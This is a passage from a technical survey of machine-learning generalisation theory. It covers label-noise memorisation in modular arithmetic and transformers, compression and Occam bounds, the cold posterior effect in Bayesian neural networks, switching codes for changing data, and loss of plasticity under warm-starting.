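To find out where the network stores the rule, Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by how periodic its weights were. In coexistence the scores formed two groups. Removing neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, lowered accuracy on the wrong labels while accuracy on new questions stayed high. Removing the most periodic neurons first had the opposite effect. Weight decay and dropout turned most of the memorising neurons into periodic ones.

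This resembles the network that Harel and colleagues constructed for their proof, in which one group of neurons computes the rule and another stores the exceptions. The separation was less clean in the experiments in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026). They used a modulus of 113 and usually trained on half the questions. The networks had between 17 and 4,097 ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and were trained for 200,000 full-batch steps.

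Test accuracy followed the double-descent pattern also seen in image classifiers. Once the network was wide enough to fit all the labels, including the wrong ones, extra width generally improved test accuracy. Stronger weight decay raised the width at which this began, because the network then needed more neurons to memorise the wrong labels. With some other activation functions, the benefit of extra width levelled off.

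In one variation, Liu and Lu forced the network to treat a + b and b + a identically. The network then could not fit random wrong labels that differed between the two orders, and wider networks no longer predicted consistently better. A heavier penalty helped, as it did with Zhu and Srebro's restricted description language, which could not add exceptions to a good rule.

### Filtering out the noise

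With 80% wrong labels, the ReLU networks answered many new questions wrongly. Liu and Lu showed that the rule was present in the weights all the same. They extracted it after training, without further learning, as follows:

1. Take one neuron and its three lists of 113 weights, for the first number, the second number and the answer.
2. Write each list as a sum of waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the 113 values. This is a discrete Fourier transform.
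3. Find the frequency with the largest wave in the answer list.
4. Keep only that frequency in all three lists and delete the rest.
5. Repeat for every neuron, then run the network with the new weights.

The filtered network answered new questions almost perfectly, even after training with 80% wrong labels. A second network built from the deleted waves still fitted most of the wrong labels but did poorly on new questions.

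The information about which operation to perform came from training, not from the filter. The filter's design uses the knowledge that the solution is periodic, but a set of waves computes addition only if their phases match, and the filter does not adjust the phases. In networks trained on addition, the two input phases added up to approximately the answer phase, as in the exact solution. In networks trained on subtraction, the difference of the input phases matched the answer phase instead, and the same filter recovered subtraction.

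Removing whole neurons worked much less well than the filter. Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by periodicity, or by the largest contribution each could make to a score, and kept the best group. This improved accuracy when there was little noise. The rule is apparently spread across most of the neurons, and many of them also help to store wrong labels. A partial test on a transformer gave a smaller improvement. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer raised accuracy on new questions from 76.8% to 87.8% and lowered accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%.

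### When wrong labels come first

In the image experiments, networks learned shared patterns before they fitted wrong labels. Liu and Lu report the opposite order for full-batch training on modular arithmetic, where accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. The difference was modest, but it appeared with several training methods and was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

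They argue that the correct and wrong labels initially pull the weights in partly conflicting directions, and that each step reduces the loss more per wrong label than per correct one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because correct examples with the same first number never share a label, while random labels often coincide. A change that links a first number to a particular answer can therefore reduce the loss on several wrong labels at once.

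Early in training on modular addition, the network has not found the rule, so it is probably memorising correct and wrong labels alike. At this stage, random labels are slightly easier to memorise than correct sums. On images, useful patterns are available almost at once and help the network learn the correct labels, so the arithmetic result doesn't imply that networks trained on images learn noise before the rule.

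Liu and Lu also claim to see the early advantage of wrong labels on MNIST, but their numbers don't support this. With 5% wrong labels, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one full-batch step. A network that gives the correct digit 2.86% of the time gives one of the other nine digits 97.14% of the time, so if the wrong labels are spread evenly over those nine, it will match about 10.8% of them by chance. One step later, the network matched more of the correct labels (46.29%) than the wrong ones (6.47%), as is usual for images.

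### Correct answers overwritten in later layers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied label noise in small transformers trained from scratch as language models. One task was ordinary addition of four-digit numbers, in which 5% of the 40,000 training examples had wrong answers. They looked mainly at the first digit of the answer.

The order of learning was the same as for images. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled examples, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorise the wrong answers after about step 5,000. By the end it reproduced nearly all of them, and its accuracy on new sums was still close to 100%.

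Du and colleagues then applied the model's output step to its intermediate layers to see which answer it would have given at each stage. For mislabelled examples, the second-to-last layer gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorised wrong digit about a tenth of the time. The last layer gave the wrong digit nearly every time, so the model still computed much of the correct answer before replacing it.

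The memorised answers also depended on this earlier computation. In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" It has to identify the mentor to answer correctly, but not to repeat a memorised wrong answer. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the model's internal state, the memorised wrong answers also became less likely, though the effect was smaller than for correct answers.

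For addition, Du and colleagues replaced the activity of neurons in the later layers with activity recorded before memorisation began. Most of the memorised answers disappeared, and accuracy on new sums rose to 100%. Memorisation had changed how existing neurons responded to particular inputs while leaving their general pattern intact, so the exceptions are not a separate list added to the rule. They obtained similar results with 2% and 10% wrong labels, and expect generalisation to collapse if the noise rate is high enough.

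### Whether a hidden rule supports the theory

A network in coexistence predicts well but cannot have a short description. In Doshi and colleagues' example, with about 4,700 training questions and 35% wrong labels, encoding the noise alone takes about 15,200 bits. The strict version of the compression account, which explains a network's predictions by the length of its whole solution, therefore fails here.

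Training also doesn't seem to find the shortest solution that fits the labels. A program that stores the rule and identifies each exception among all possible questions needs about 17,100 bits for the exceptions, 12% more than the minimum. Manoj and Srebro proved that, with two classes, the shortest program gives wrong labels to new inputs at the same rate as they occur in the training set. If this carries over to many classes, the shortest solution would get about 35% of new questions wrong. The trained network gets almost none wrong, so it behaves more like the slightly longer program.

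A weaker version of the account fits the results better. It says that the part of the network that determines its answers to new questions is compact, and that regularisation favours this part over the stored exceptions. Liu and Lu's filter reduces each neuron from 339 weights to seven numbers (one frequency, three amplitudes and three phases), and prediction improves. Strong weight decay can have much the same effect during training. This supports the reply that a network trained on noisy labels may combine a short rule with a long list of exceptions, although the two share neurons and intermediate results.

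The weaker version has no comparable guarantee. The Occam bound applies to the filtered network, but that network disagrees with 80% of the training labels, and guessing gives an error of about 99%. With about 6,400 examples, the bound beats guessing only if the description is shorter than about 670 bits. A short program for modular addition could meet that limit, but a filtered network with hundreds of neurons almost certainly could not. Using the filter also requires knowing the form of the rule in advance, and for most tasks nobody does.

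## Experiments with priors in Bayesian neural networks

For most tasks, nobody knows the shortest rule in advance, but we can choose a description language and test whether it leads to good predictions. A Bayesian neural network makes that choice explicit through a prior over its weight settings, which gives each setting a code length. It predicts by averaging over many settings instead of relying on one trained network.

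### Temperature as a penalty weight

The average counts each setting w in proportion to its prior probability times the likelihood, the probability it gives to the training labels. The usual prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0, the same prior that connects weight decay to code length. Experimenters often add a temperature T:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto e^{-U(w)/T}, \qquad U(w) = -\ln P(D \mid w) - \ln p(w).$$

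Apart from rounding, U(w) is the length of the two-part code in natural-logarithm units. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, which should predict best if both the prior and the likelihood are right. As T falls, the average concentrates on weights with a small U. At T = 0 only the most probable weights remain, and training with weight decay searches for these.

A variant divides only the log-likelihood by T. The result is the distribution Q that minimises

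$$\mathbb{E}_Q[-\ln P(D \mid w)] + T\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P),$$

so T acts as the penalty weight λ on description length. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, points out that with a Gaussian prior the two versions differ only in the prior's variance. In both, a temperature below 1 means trusting the data more than Bayes' rule allows.

### Better predictions at low temperatures

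In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that Bayesian networks predict better when the temperature T is well below 1. They call this the cold posterior effect. They tested the 20-layer convolutional network ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text network on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. To draw weights from the posterior, they added random noise with variance proportional to T to each gradient step.

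At T = 1, the average over sampled networks did worse than a single network trained normally, which classified 92.2% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy improved markedly once T was below 0.1, and the average still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. On IMDB, the best values of T were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Wenzel and colleagues ruled out several technical causes:

- On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior itself, T = 1 was best, as theory requires, and their sampler agreed with a more exact one.
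- Low temperatures remained best at every batch size from 32 to 256.
- Sampling more networks would not have helped enough. They estimated that an infinite number at T = 1 would still need 0.34 natural-logarithm units, or about half a bit, per CIFAR-10 test label, which is more than at low temperatures.

They suspected the prior. A network with weights drawn from it tends to assign the same few classes to every image. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and deeper or wider networks did best at even lower temperatures.

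### A repair in the opposite direction

In theory, inference with a misspecified model should give the data less weight. SafeBayes raises the likelihood to a power below 1, which corresponds to T above 1, and Zhu and Srebro's worst-case error falls as the penalty weight rises from 0 to well above 1. Results specific to neural networks don't explain the experiments either. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) proves that the posterior approaches the truth at the best possible rate for every power below 1, but notes that experiments favour powers above 1.

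Part of the answer may be that benchmark labels contain very little noise. At a penalty weight of 0.1, Zhu and Srebro's formula guarantees an error below one half only if the best hypothesis is wrong on fewer than about 1.3% of examples, which is possible when labels are nearly clean. At a weight of 0.001, the limit is about one example in 15,000.

### Other priors over the weights

Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, looked for better priors by examining the weights of networks trained in the ordinary way. In fully connected networks, very large weights were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. In convolutional networks, weights applied to neighbouring pixels tended to be similar.

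Both patterns suggest using a different code for the weights. Under a Gaussian prior, a weight five standard deviations from zero takes about 18 more bits to encode than a weight of zero. Under a Laplace prior with the same variance, one of the heavy-tailed priors tested, it takes only about 10 more. A prior that links neighbouring weights likewise gives smooth filters shorter codes.

The new priors had different effects in different networks:

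- In fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, heavy-tailed priors generally improved predictions and removed or reversed the cold posterior effect.
- In convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect but gave worse predictions.
- In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a prior with linked weights improved predictions most at low temperatures, which made the effect larger.

Temperatures above 1, the direction that the theory recommends, made predictions worse under every prior they tested.

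A poor prior could therefore explain the effect in fully connected networks, but the effect there is small. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, put it at about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. In the larger image networks, where the effect matters more, a better prior did not remove it. Fortuin and colleagues accept that a prior they did not try might remove it.

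### Labels cleaner than the likelihood assumes

Aitchison attributes the problem to the likelihood, because the people who build image benchmarks discard ambiguous pictures, which makes the remaining labels more reliable than a single person's judgement. Suppose S people label each image independently and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. If each person says "cat" with probability p, the chance that they all do is p^S. With seven labellers, this is 93% for p = 0.99 but only 3% for p = 0.6. The correct likelihood for such a unanimous label is the usual one raised to the power S, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/S.

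To test this, Aitchison used galaxy photographs, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One dataset contained 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and another contained the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature cut test error by about two-thirds on the second dataset and by roughly 20% on the first. However, galaxies that people agree on are also easier to classify, so the datasets differ in more than the reliability of their labels.

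In another test, Aitchison trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with about 50 human labels each, and the cold posterior effect almost disappeared. This is weak evidence for the theory. The labellers nearly always agreed, so using 50 labels is almost the same as raising the likelihood of one label to the power 50, which would remove the need for a low temperature whatever the original cause. Aitchison concedes that the result is unsurprising.

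The most informative experiment added wrong labels to CIFAR-10. As the noise rate rose, the advantage of low temperatures shrank until temperatures close to 1 did better. The network and the prior stayed the same, so the best temperature must depend on how noisy the labels are.

Kapoor and colleagues explain why the standard likelihood assumes too much noise. Suppose that, before seeing an image's label, the learner considers every assignment of probabilities to the C classes equally likely. After it sees one label, the expected probability of that class is only 2/(C + 1). This is Laplace's rule applied separately to each image. At temperature T it becomes

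$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}.$$

With ten classes, the learner is 18% confident in a training label at T = 1 and 99% confident at T = 0.001, the temperature that worked best in the CIFAR-10 experiments. A real network's prior is not uniform in this way and links the predictions for different images, so the formula shows only the direction of the error.

They then kept T = 1 and changed the prior to favour weights that give confident predictions on the training images, regardless of the predicted class. The cold posterior effect disappeared on CIFAR-10, and accuracy was close to the best achieved at low temperatures. This prior depends on the training images but not on their labels, so it gives a valid code for sending the labels to a receiver who already has the images. The Occam bound, however, requires a code fixed before either the images or the labels are drawn.

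A lower temperature should make networks memorise more of the wrong labels, which would explain the reversal Aitchison found. Neither Aitchison nor Kapoor and colleagues counted how many wrong labels the sampled networks reproduced. Kapoor and colleagues measured the average fit to the training data, but this average does not separate memorised labels from learned patterns.

### Random changes to the training images

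Data augmentation also affects the best temperature. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) left out augmentation in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* and sampled the posterior as accurately as they could with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method follows the full-batch gradient and, given enough time, draws from the true posterior. Some samples took tens of thousands of passes through the training data, spread over 512 processors.

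Under these conditions, T = 1 was close to optimal, and the Bayesian average predicted better than ordinary training. Performance barely depended on the prior's variance, and Gaussian and logistic priors gave similar results. Fortuin and colleagues also found that the effect almost vanished in ResNet-20 without augmentation.

Kapoor and colleagues worked out how augmentation changes the posterior. Suppose each image has K altered versions and each training step uses one of them at random. Over many steps, every version contributes only a fraction 1/K of the image's weight, so the sampler behaves as if the likelihood were

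$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_{i1}\,p_{i2}\cdots p_{iK}\right)^{1/K},$$

where p_{ik} is the probability of image i's label under the network's prediction for the kth version of that image. If the network treated the versions as unrelated images, this would be the same as training at a temperature of K, and cooling to 1/K would cancel it. If the versions were identical, the factors would multiply back to the ordinary likelihood and no correction would be necessary. Real augmentations lie between these extremes.

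On CIFAR-10, the temperature that gave the shortest code length on test labels was T = 1 for a single kind of flip (K = 2), 0.01 to 0.1 for random crops (K around 100), and 0.0001 or less for a much more varied set of alterations. Augmentation also worsened the fit to the original training images at a wide range of temperatures, which is further evidence that it makes the network give too little weight to the labels.

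Wenzel and colleagues found a cold posterior effect on IMDB without using augmentation, so augmentation cannot explain that result. Izmailov and colleagues found no such effect on IMDB, and the difference may be due to the sampling method or the prior. Kapoor and colleagues also cite two other studies. Lorenzo Noci and colleagues produced the effect without augmentation by shrinking the training set, and Seth Nabarro and colleagues still found it after deriving a proper likelihood for augmented images.

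### How much noise the model assumes

These results suggest that a higher temperature helps when the model assumes too little noise, and a lower one when it assumes too much. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, half the points had no noise and the others had twice the assumed average, so the learner gave the noisy points too much weight and a higher temperature helped. In image classification, the labels are nearly always correct, but the standard likelihood and augmentation together give them too little weight, so a lower temperature helps.

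*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) similarly concludes that misspecification leads to a cold posterior effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it fits even the training data poorly. The proofs for misspecified models concern the opposite problem, in which a hypothesis fits the training data well by luck. These results don't contradict each other, but a practitioner can't use the theory to determine in advance which problem a given network has.

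Whether cooling is still Bayesian inference is partly a question about codes. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/T multiplies every label's code length by 1/T. When T is below 1, the new lengths still satisfy Kraft's inequality, but the code wastes space, as if it reserved a codeword for a class that never occurs. Wenzel and colleagues rejected this extra-class interpretation as incoherent, while Kapoor and colleagues find it reasonable and add that cooling can also be treated as having seen each label 1/T times.

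Assuming too much noise explains most of the image results, but probably not every case. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures also improved Bayesian networks that learn to play simple video games, with 50 runs at each temperature. These networks learn from rewards, so carefully selected human labels cannot be the cause. *Position* (2026), which argues for wider use of sampling methods, attributes much of the effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes the augmentation explanation as disputed because some architectures show the effect without augmentation.

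In compression terms, the cold posterior effect shows that penalising description length more heavily can make predictions worse, even when the network has far more weights than examples. Ordinary training may already penalise length less than the code implies. Aitchison found a very strong preference for low temperatures when searching for a single best setting of the weights, and notes that the best weight decay in practice is usually much weaker than a sensible Gaussian prior would suggest.

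### Pixels that never varied in training

Even an accurately computed posterior can predict badly when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Izmailov and colleagues found that their Bayesian networks did surprisingly poorly under such shifts. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), a second paper led by Izmailov, uses an example from MNIST to explain why.

Many pixels near the edge of MNIST images are zero in every training image. In a fully connected network, the weights on these pixels are multiplied by zero, so they have no effect on the likelihood and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each sampled network therefore draws these weights at random from the prior. They don't affect the predictions while the pixels stay at zero. If the test images contain random noise, each network multiplies the noise by its random weights, and the predictions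 get worse.

Searching for the single most probable setting of the weights avoids this problem. The prior alone determines the unused weights, and a Gaussian prior is highest at zero, so those weights become zero and the pixels have no effect on the network's output. Weight decay has the same effect on an ordinary network if training continues long enough.

The random weights add nothing to the description length that PAC-Bayes bounds use, because their posterior is identical to their prior and the divergence between the two is zero. A solution can therefore have a short description by this measure and still predict badly on shifted inputs, which the bounds do not cover. Kapoor and colleagues report that a prior designed around the variation in the training inputs partly fixes the problem.

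### When the shortest code picks the wrong model

Bayesian methods also provide a code length for comparing whole models, such as two architectures with their priors. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior:

$$P(D) = \int P(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

with the inputs taken as given. The product form shows that its negative logarithm to base 2 is a prequential code length.

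*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, 2022) shows that marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with generalisation. Choosing a model's settings by marginal likelihood can lead to underfitting or overfitting.

The prequential form shows how the rankings can differ. Suppose model A needs 2 bits for each of the first 200 labels and 0.1 bits for each of the next 800, a total of 480 bits. Model B needs 0.4 bits for every label, a total of 400. B has the higher marginal likelihood, although A predicts much better by the end. A poor prior can produce this pattern because the extra bits it adds for the early labels stay in the total even after the data have corrected it.

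Lotfi proposes a conditional marginal likelihood as a partial remedy. It scores only the later labels, given the earlier ones, and matches generalisation more closely. In the example, leaving out the first 200 labels gives A 80 bits and B 320. But like the error bounds whose prior was trained on part of the data, this measure leaves out the bits used during early learning, so it provides weaker evidence about whether a short description explains the good predictions.

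## Data whose source changes

The Occam bound assumes a single source, so after the source changes it no longer gives a guarantee for a short hypothesis that fitted the old data. For example, Bayesian networks can predict badly when normally blank pixels contain noise. Coin tosses show the problem with simpler numbers.

Suppose we toss a coin that lands heads 90% of the time 500 times, then switch to one that lands heads 10% of the time for another 500. After the first 500 tosses, the hypothesis "always heads" has a training error of about 10%. If encoding it takes 5 bits, the Occam bound limits its error on new tosses to about 18% at 95% confidence. On the next 500 tosses, it is wrong about 90% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the new tosses come from the same coin as the training tosses.

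Code lengths change just as sharply. A code designed for the first coin takes about 0.47 bits per toss before the change and 3.0 bits afterwards, three times as many as a plain list. A learner that fits a single coin to all 1,000 tosses finds that half of them are heads and needs about 1,000 bits, so it has compressed nothing. A description with two coins is much shorter:

- The tosses take 469 bits, given the right coin for each half.
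- The switch point takes about 10 bits, because there are about 1,000 places where it could be.
- The two frequencies of heads take about 9 bits.

The total is about 490 bits. The data therefore have a short description, but only in a language that can express a change. Laplace's rule, which estimates the frequency of heads from all the earlier tosses, cannot express a change and needs about 1,005 bits. At the end it still gives heads a probability of one half, because it weights the oldest tosses as heavily as the newest.

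### Codes that allow switching

Tim van Erven, Peter Grünwald and Steven de Rooij developed codes that let a learner switch from one way of predicting to another partway through the data. The sender doesn't need to know the switch point in advance, because the code puts a prior on all the possible switch points and averages their predictions. If each of 1,000 switch points has a prior weight of 1/1,000, the average gives the data at least a thousandth of the probability that the best switch point gives them. The code therefore needs at most about 10 bits more than a code built for that switch point.

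Recording the positions of k switches among n examples takes about log₂(n choose k) bits. If the two coins alternated at 100 irregular moments, this would take about 464 bits, and using the right coin each time would save only 531. Switching is worthwhile only if each source lasts long enough to save more bits than it takes to record the change.

Switching can also help when the source stays the same. In the earlier comparison of two models by marginal likelihood, model A took 480 bits in total and model B took 400, although A predicted better after the first 200 labels. A code that starts with B and then switches to A needs only about 170 bits, including those that encode the switch point. Van Erven and his co-authors designed their codes for cases like this, where a complex model predicts worse than a simple one at first but better later. Ordinary Bayesian averaging shifts to the complex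 model too late, because that model must first make up for its early losses.

A switching code can account for past changes in the data's source, but it cannot predict the next one. The learner also has to collect new evidence after each change. For a 5-bit hypothesis, the Occam penalty is about 0.25 with 50 tosses from the second coin, compared with 0.08 with 500. The coding argument also assumes that the learner can start a fresh model after the switch. A neural network usually continues training from its existing weights, which can make the new data harder to learn.

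### Starting from trained weights

Training a network on part of a dataset and then on all of it is called warm-starting. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams reported in 2020 that warm-started networks predicted new images worse than networks trained on the whole dataset from random weights, although both fitted the training set equally well. Maximilian Igl and colleagues studied related harm in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and its data change as its behaviour changes. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that networks trained on long sequences of tasks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones.

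This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, since a network may still perform old tasks well while learning new ones badly. Some networks that lose plasticity can no longer fit the new training data, while others fit it but predict new examples poorly. The warm-started networks had only the second problem.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested the two separately. To test fitting, they trained a four-layer network on MNIST images with random labels, then repeatedly replaced all the labels with new random ones and trained it again. Without regularisation, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 sets of labels. Random labels contain no pattern, so the network could fit them only by memorising, and it had lost that ability.

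Two experiments tested prediction using tasks with a pattern to learn. In one, each task rearranged the pixels of handwritten characters in a new way. Test accuracy fell by only about 10% over 100 tasks, perhaps because the network could reuse what it had learned about the images. In the other, a small transformer was trained on a new letter cipher in each task. Its score on new text, which measures how many letters and adjacent pairs of letters match the correct answer, fell to 20% after 50 tasks.

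Warm-starting is awkward for the compression account even when the source does not change. If the first images are a random sample of the full dataset, the warm-started and fresh networks finish with the same training data from the same source. A learner that searched for the shortest total description would ignore the order in which the images arrived, so the effect of warm-starting is further evidence that ordinary training does not search this way. The warm-started network may have a longer description than the fresh one, which would fit the theory, but the recent studies discussed here did not measure code length.

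### Duplicate units

If old weights are a bad starting point, one might expect gradient descent to change them until they are useful again. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove that in some cases it cannot. They describe sets of weight settings that gradient descent cannot leave, which mathematicians call invariant sub-manifolds. Such a set M has fewer dimensions than the space of all weights θ, and at each of its points the gradient of the loss L lies along M:

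$$\nabla L(\theta) \in T_\theta M \quad \text{for every } \theta \in M.$$

Here T_θM contains the directions that stay within M to first order. If M is curved, a finite step in one of these directions could still leave it. The sets in the proof are flat, so steps of any size in these directions stay inside. Sets that keep the parameters inside for any training data matter most, because switching to a new task cannot move the parameters out.

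A network with two hidden units shows how this works. Its output for an input x is

$$y = w_1\,\varphi(a_1 x) + w_2\,\varphi(a_2 x),$$

where φ is the activation function. If e is the derivative of the loss with respect to y, the gradients for unit i are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = e\,w_i\,\varphi'(a_i x)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = e\,\varphi(a_i x).$$

Suppose the units are duplicates, with a₁ = a₂ and w₁ = w₂. Both then receive the same gradients whatever the targets are, so they remain duplicates after every step. For example, let φ be the ReLU function, both a's be 1, both w's be 0.5 and x be 1. The output is 1. With a target of 3, a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes both a's to 1.1 and both w's to 0.7. The output rises to 1.54, so the network is learning, but it can only learn what a network with one hidden unit could.

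The loss of flexibility is greater in a larger network. If two neighbouring layers have 128 units each and every unit has one duplicate, the 16,384 weights between the layers can change in only 4,096 independent ways. Joudaki and colleagues also prove that units can behave as copies without having identical weights. This happens when all the units in a group have the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer and the same total outgoing weight to each group in the next layer.

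Training can also get stuck when units freeze. If a unit's activation function has zero slope for every input, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, so they stop changing. For example, a ReLU unit with a very negative bias always outputs zero. This proof assumes that the unit stays frozen on all the inputs it receives, so a new task with very different inputs could make its weights start changing again.

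### How firmly the traps hold

Networks start from random weights, so exact duplicate units seldom arise naturally. Joudaki and colleagues created them by training a network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, doubling its width by copying its units, and training it for another 500 epochs. The copies remained exact duplicates under both ordinary stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Choosing random batches of examples doesn't make the copies diverge, because every example gives both copies the same gradient.

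Small disturbances did help. In fully connected networks, one step with random noise 1% the size of the gradient was enough to start separating the copies. Dropout also worked, because it can switch off one copy and leave the other on. Vision transformers also escaped after a small disturbance, but did not move far from the trap.

Joudaki and colleagues list weight decay as another possible way out. In the two-unit example, however, ordinary weight decay shrinks both copies by the same factor, so they stay identical. A penalty that pulls each weight towards its own random starting value could separate them.

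The proof that escape is impossible therefore applies only to exact duplicates and permanently frozen units. For near-duplicates, escape depends on whether gradient descent pushes the units together or apart. Joudaki and colleagues found that the traps were often unstable, so small differences tended to grow in at least some directions. They leave a full stability analysis for later work.

### Compression as a cause of lost plasticity

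Joudaki and colleagues also claim the compression that helps a network on fixed data leads it into these traps. They measure compression by effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a layer's outputs vary. Late in training on a fixed classification task, the outputs for images of the same class tend to converge to a single point, an effect called neural collapse. With five classes, the outputs then vary in only about four directions, even if the layer has hundreds of units. Many units become redundant, and some may become duplicates of each other.

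A network with many duplicate or inactive units also has a shorter description, because the code can record a duplicate by pointing to the original and can leave out units that always output zero. If the claim is right, a short solution to the current task can make the next task harder to learn. The Occam bound doesn't rule this out, because it gives no guarantee about further training.

The theoretical argument starts from the correlations between units. Let C be the matrix of correlations between the inputs to a layer's activation functions, with entries C_ij, and let r be a version of effective rank,

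$$r(C) = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\|C\|_F^2},$$

where tr C is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖C‖_F² is the sum of all the squared entries. For two units with correlation 0.5, r is 4/2.5 = 1.6. If they are independent it is 2, and if they are duplicates it is 1. Joudaki and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian inputs, a nonlinear activation function multiplies r by at least

$$1 + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{i\ne j} C_{ij}^2\,(1-C_{ij}^2)}{\|C\|_F^2}.$$

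The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the activation function. For two units with correlation 0.5, the factor is 1 + 0.15γ. The rank can stay the same only if every correlation is 0, 1 or −1. Joudaki and colleagues infer that a network whose rank has stabilised must contain unrelated units and exact copies or opposites.

This supports the claim less directly than it may seem. The theorem describes how correlations change as signals pass through one layer, not during training. It also allows every correlation to be 0, in which case there are no duplicates. Frozen units have a different explanation, since a more negative ReLU bias increases γ, which helps raise the rank. On this account, duplicates come from compression and frozen units from pressure towards more varied outputs.

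Joudaki and colleagues split the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet into 40 tasks of five classes each and trained the network on each task for 500 steps. They counted a unit as dead if its output was almost exactly zero for over 95% of the examples, and two units as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their outputs was above 0.95. As training accuracy fell, the number of dead or duplicate units rose and effective rank declined, although the pattern depended on the architecture. These results concern the network's ability to fit new data, and the correlation does not show that compression causes the loss of that ability.

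In another experiment, Joudaki and colleagues changed the training method partway through. A small network had to predict the output of another network while some of the input bits slowly changed. For the first 2.5 million examples they used ordinary gradient descent, and the network's effective rank fell while its error rose. They then switched to continual backpropagation, a method by Dohare and colleagues that replaces the least useful units with fresh ones, and the rank rose while the error fell. This is better evidence than a correlation, but replacing units changes more than rank, so the experiment does not isolate compression as the cause.

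### Raising the effective learning rate

In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Clare Lyle and colleagues argue instead that warm-started networks predict poorly because they fit the new data without changing their internal features enough. During grokking, the same kind of feature change replaces features that memorise the training data, so the team tested whether a method that speeds up grokking also helps a warm-started network.

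The method depends on the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate η adjusted for the size of the weights. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, make its output nearly independent of the overall size of many weights. If all these weights double, the gradient halves, and the step is a quarter as large relative to the weights. The effective learning rate for gradient descent is therefore η/‖θ‖². For Adam, which largely removes the effect of gradient size, it is η/‖θ‖. Weights tend to grow during long training, so each step changes the network less and less, even if η stays constant.

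Lyle and colleagues prevented this growth by rescaling the weights during training. They raised the learning rate again when new data arrived, either on a fixed schedule or when a statistical test detected a lasting change in the loss.

Convolutional networks trained on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the whole dataset for another 70. With the rescaled weights and renewed learning rate, final test accuracy was the same regardless of how much data the first phase used. Without rescaling, the networks did worse, although their training steps were similar in absolute size. Their features also changed less in the second phase, as measured by which units were active for each image and how similar the network's outputs were for different images.

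The number of dead units was a poor guide to which networks would predict badly. Training settings that produced more dead units overall had larger warm-start gaps, but starting from a smaller dataset could leave a network with more dead units and no large gap. The results of Joudaki and colleagues concern fitting, so they do not conflict with this finding, but it suggests that the two forms of lost plasticity need different explanations.

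Changing the features was not always enough. In one modular arithmetic experiment with normalisation layers, a high effective learning rate failed until the experimenters also shrank the scale factors in those layers. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, repeatedly raising the learning rate helped in some games and made training unstable in others. Raising it only early in training and then keeping it low worked much better when the network made many updates for each new piece of experience.

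### Sudden and gradual changes

Most studies of plasticity switch abruptly from one task to another, whereas many real changes are slower. The word "sick", for example, acquired a positive meaning while people still used the old one. Liu and Mou therefore asked whether sudden switches make plasticity loss look worse than it would be in practice. They inserted intermediate tasks in three ways:

- For random labels, they gradually replaced each old label with equal probabilities for all classes, then moved from those to the new label.
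- For rearranged pixels, they averaged the old and new versions of each image, with increasing weight on the new one.
- In a more general method, they trained on a mixture of examples from both tasks and gradually increased the share from the new task.

Smoother transitions preserved more plasticity. With sudden changes, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks on randomly labelled MNIST and 12 on the cipher. Splitting each transition into two steps reduced the loss of plasticity, and splitting it into 50 kept performance nearly perfect throughout the comparison. In the main MNIST experiment, however, some loss of plasticity remained after task 35 even with gradual changes.

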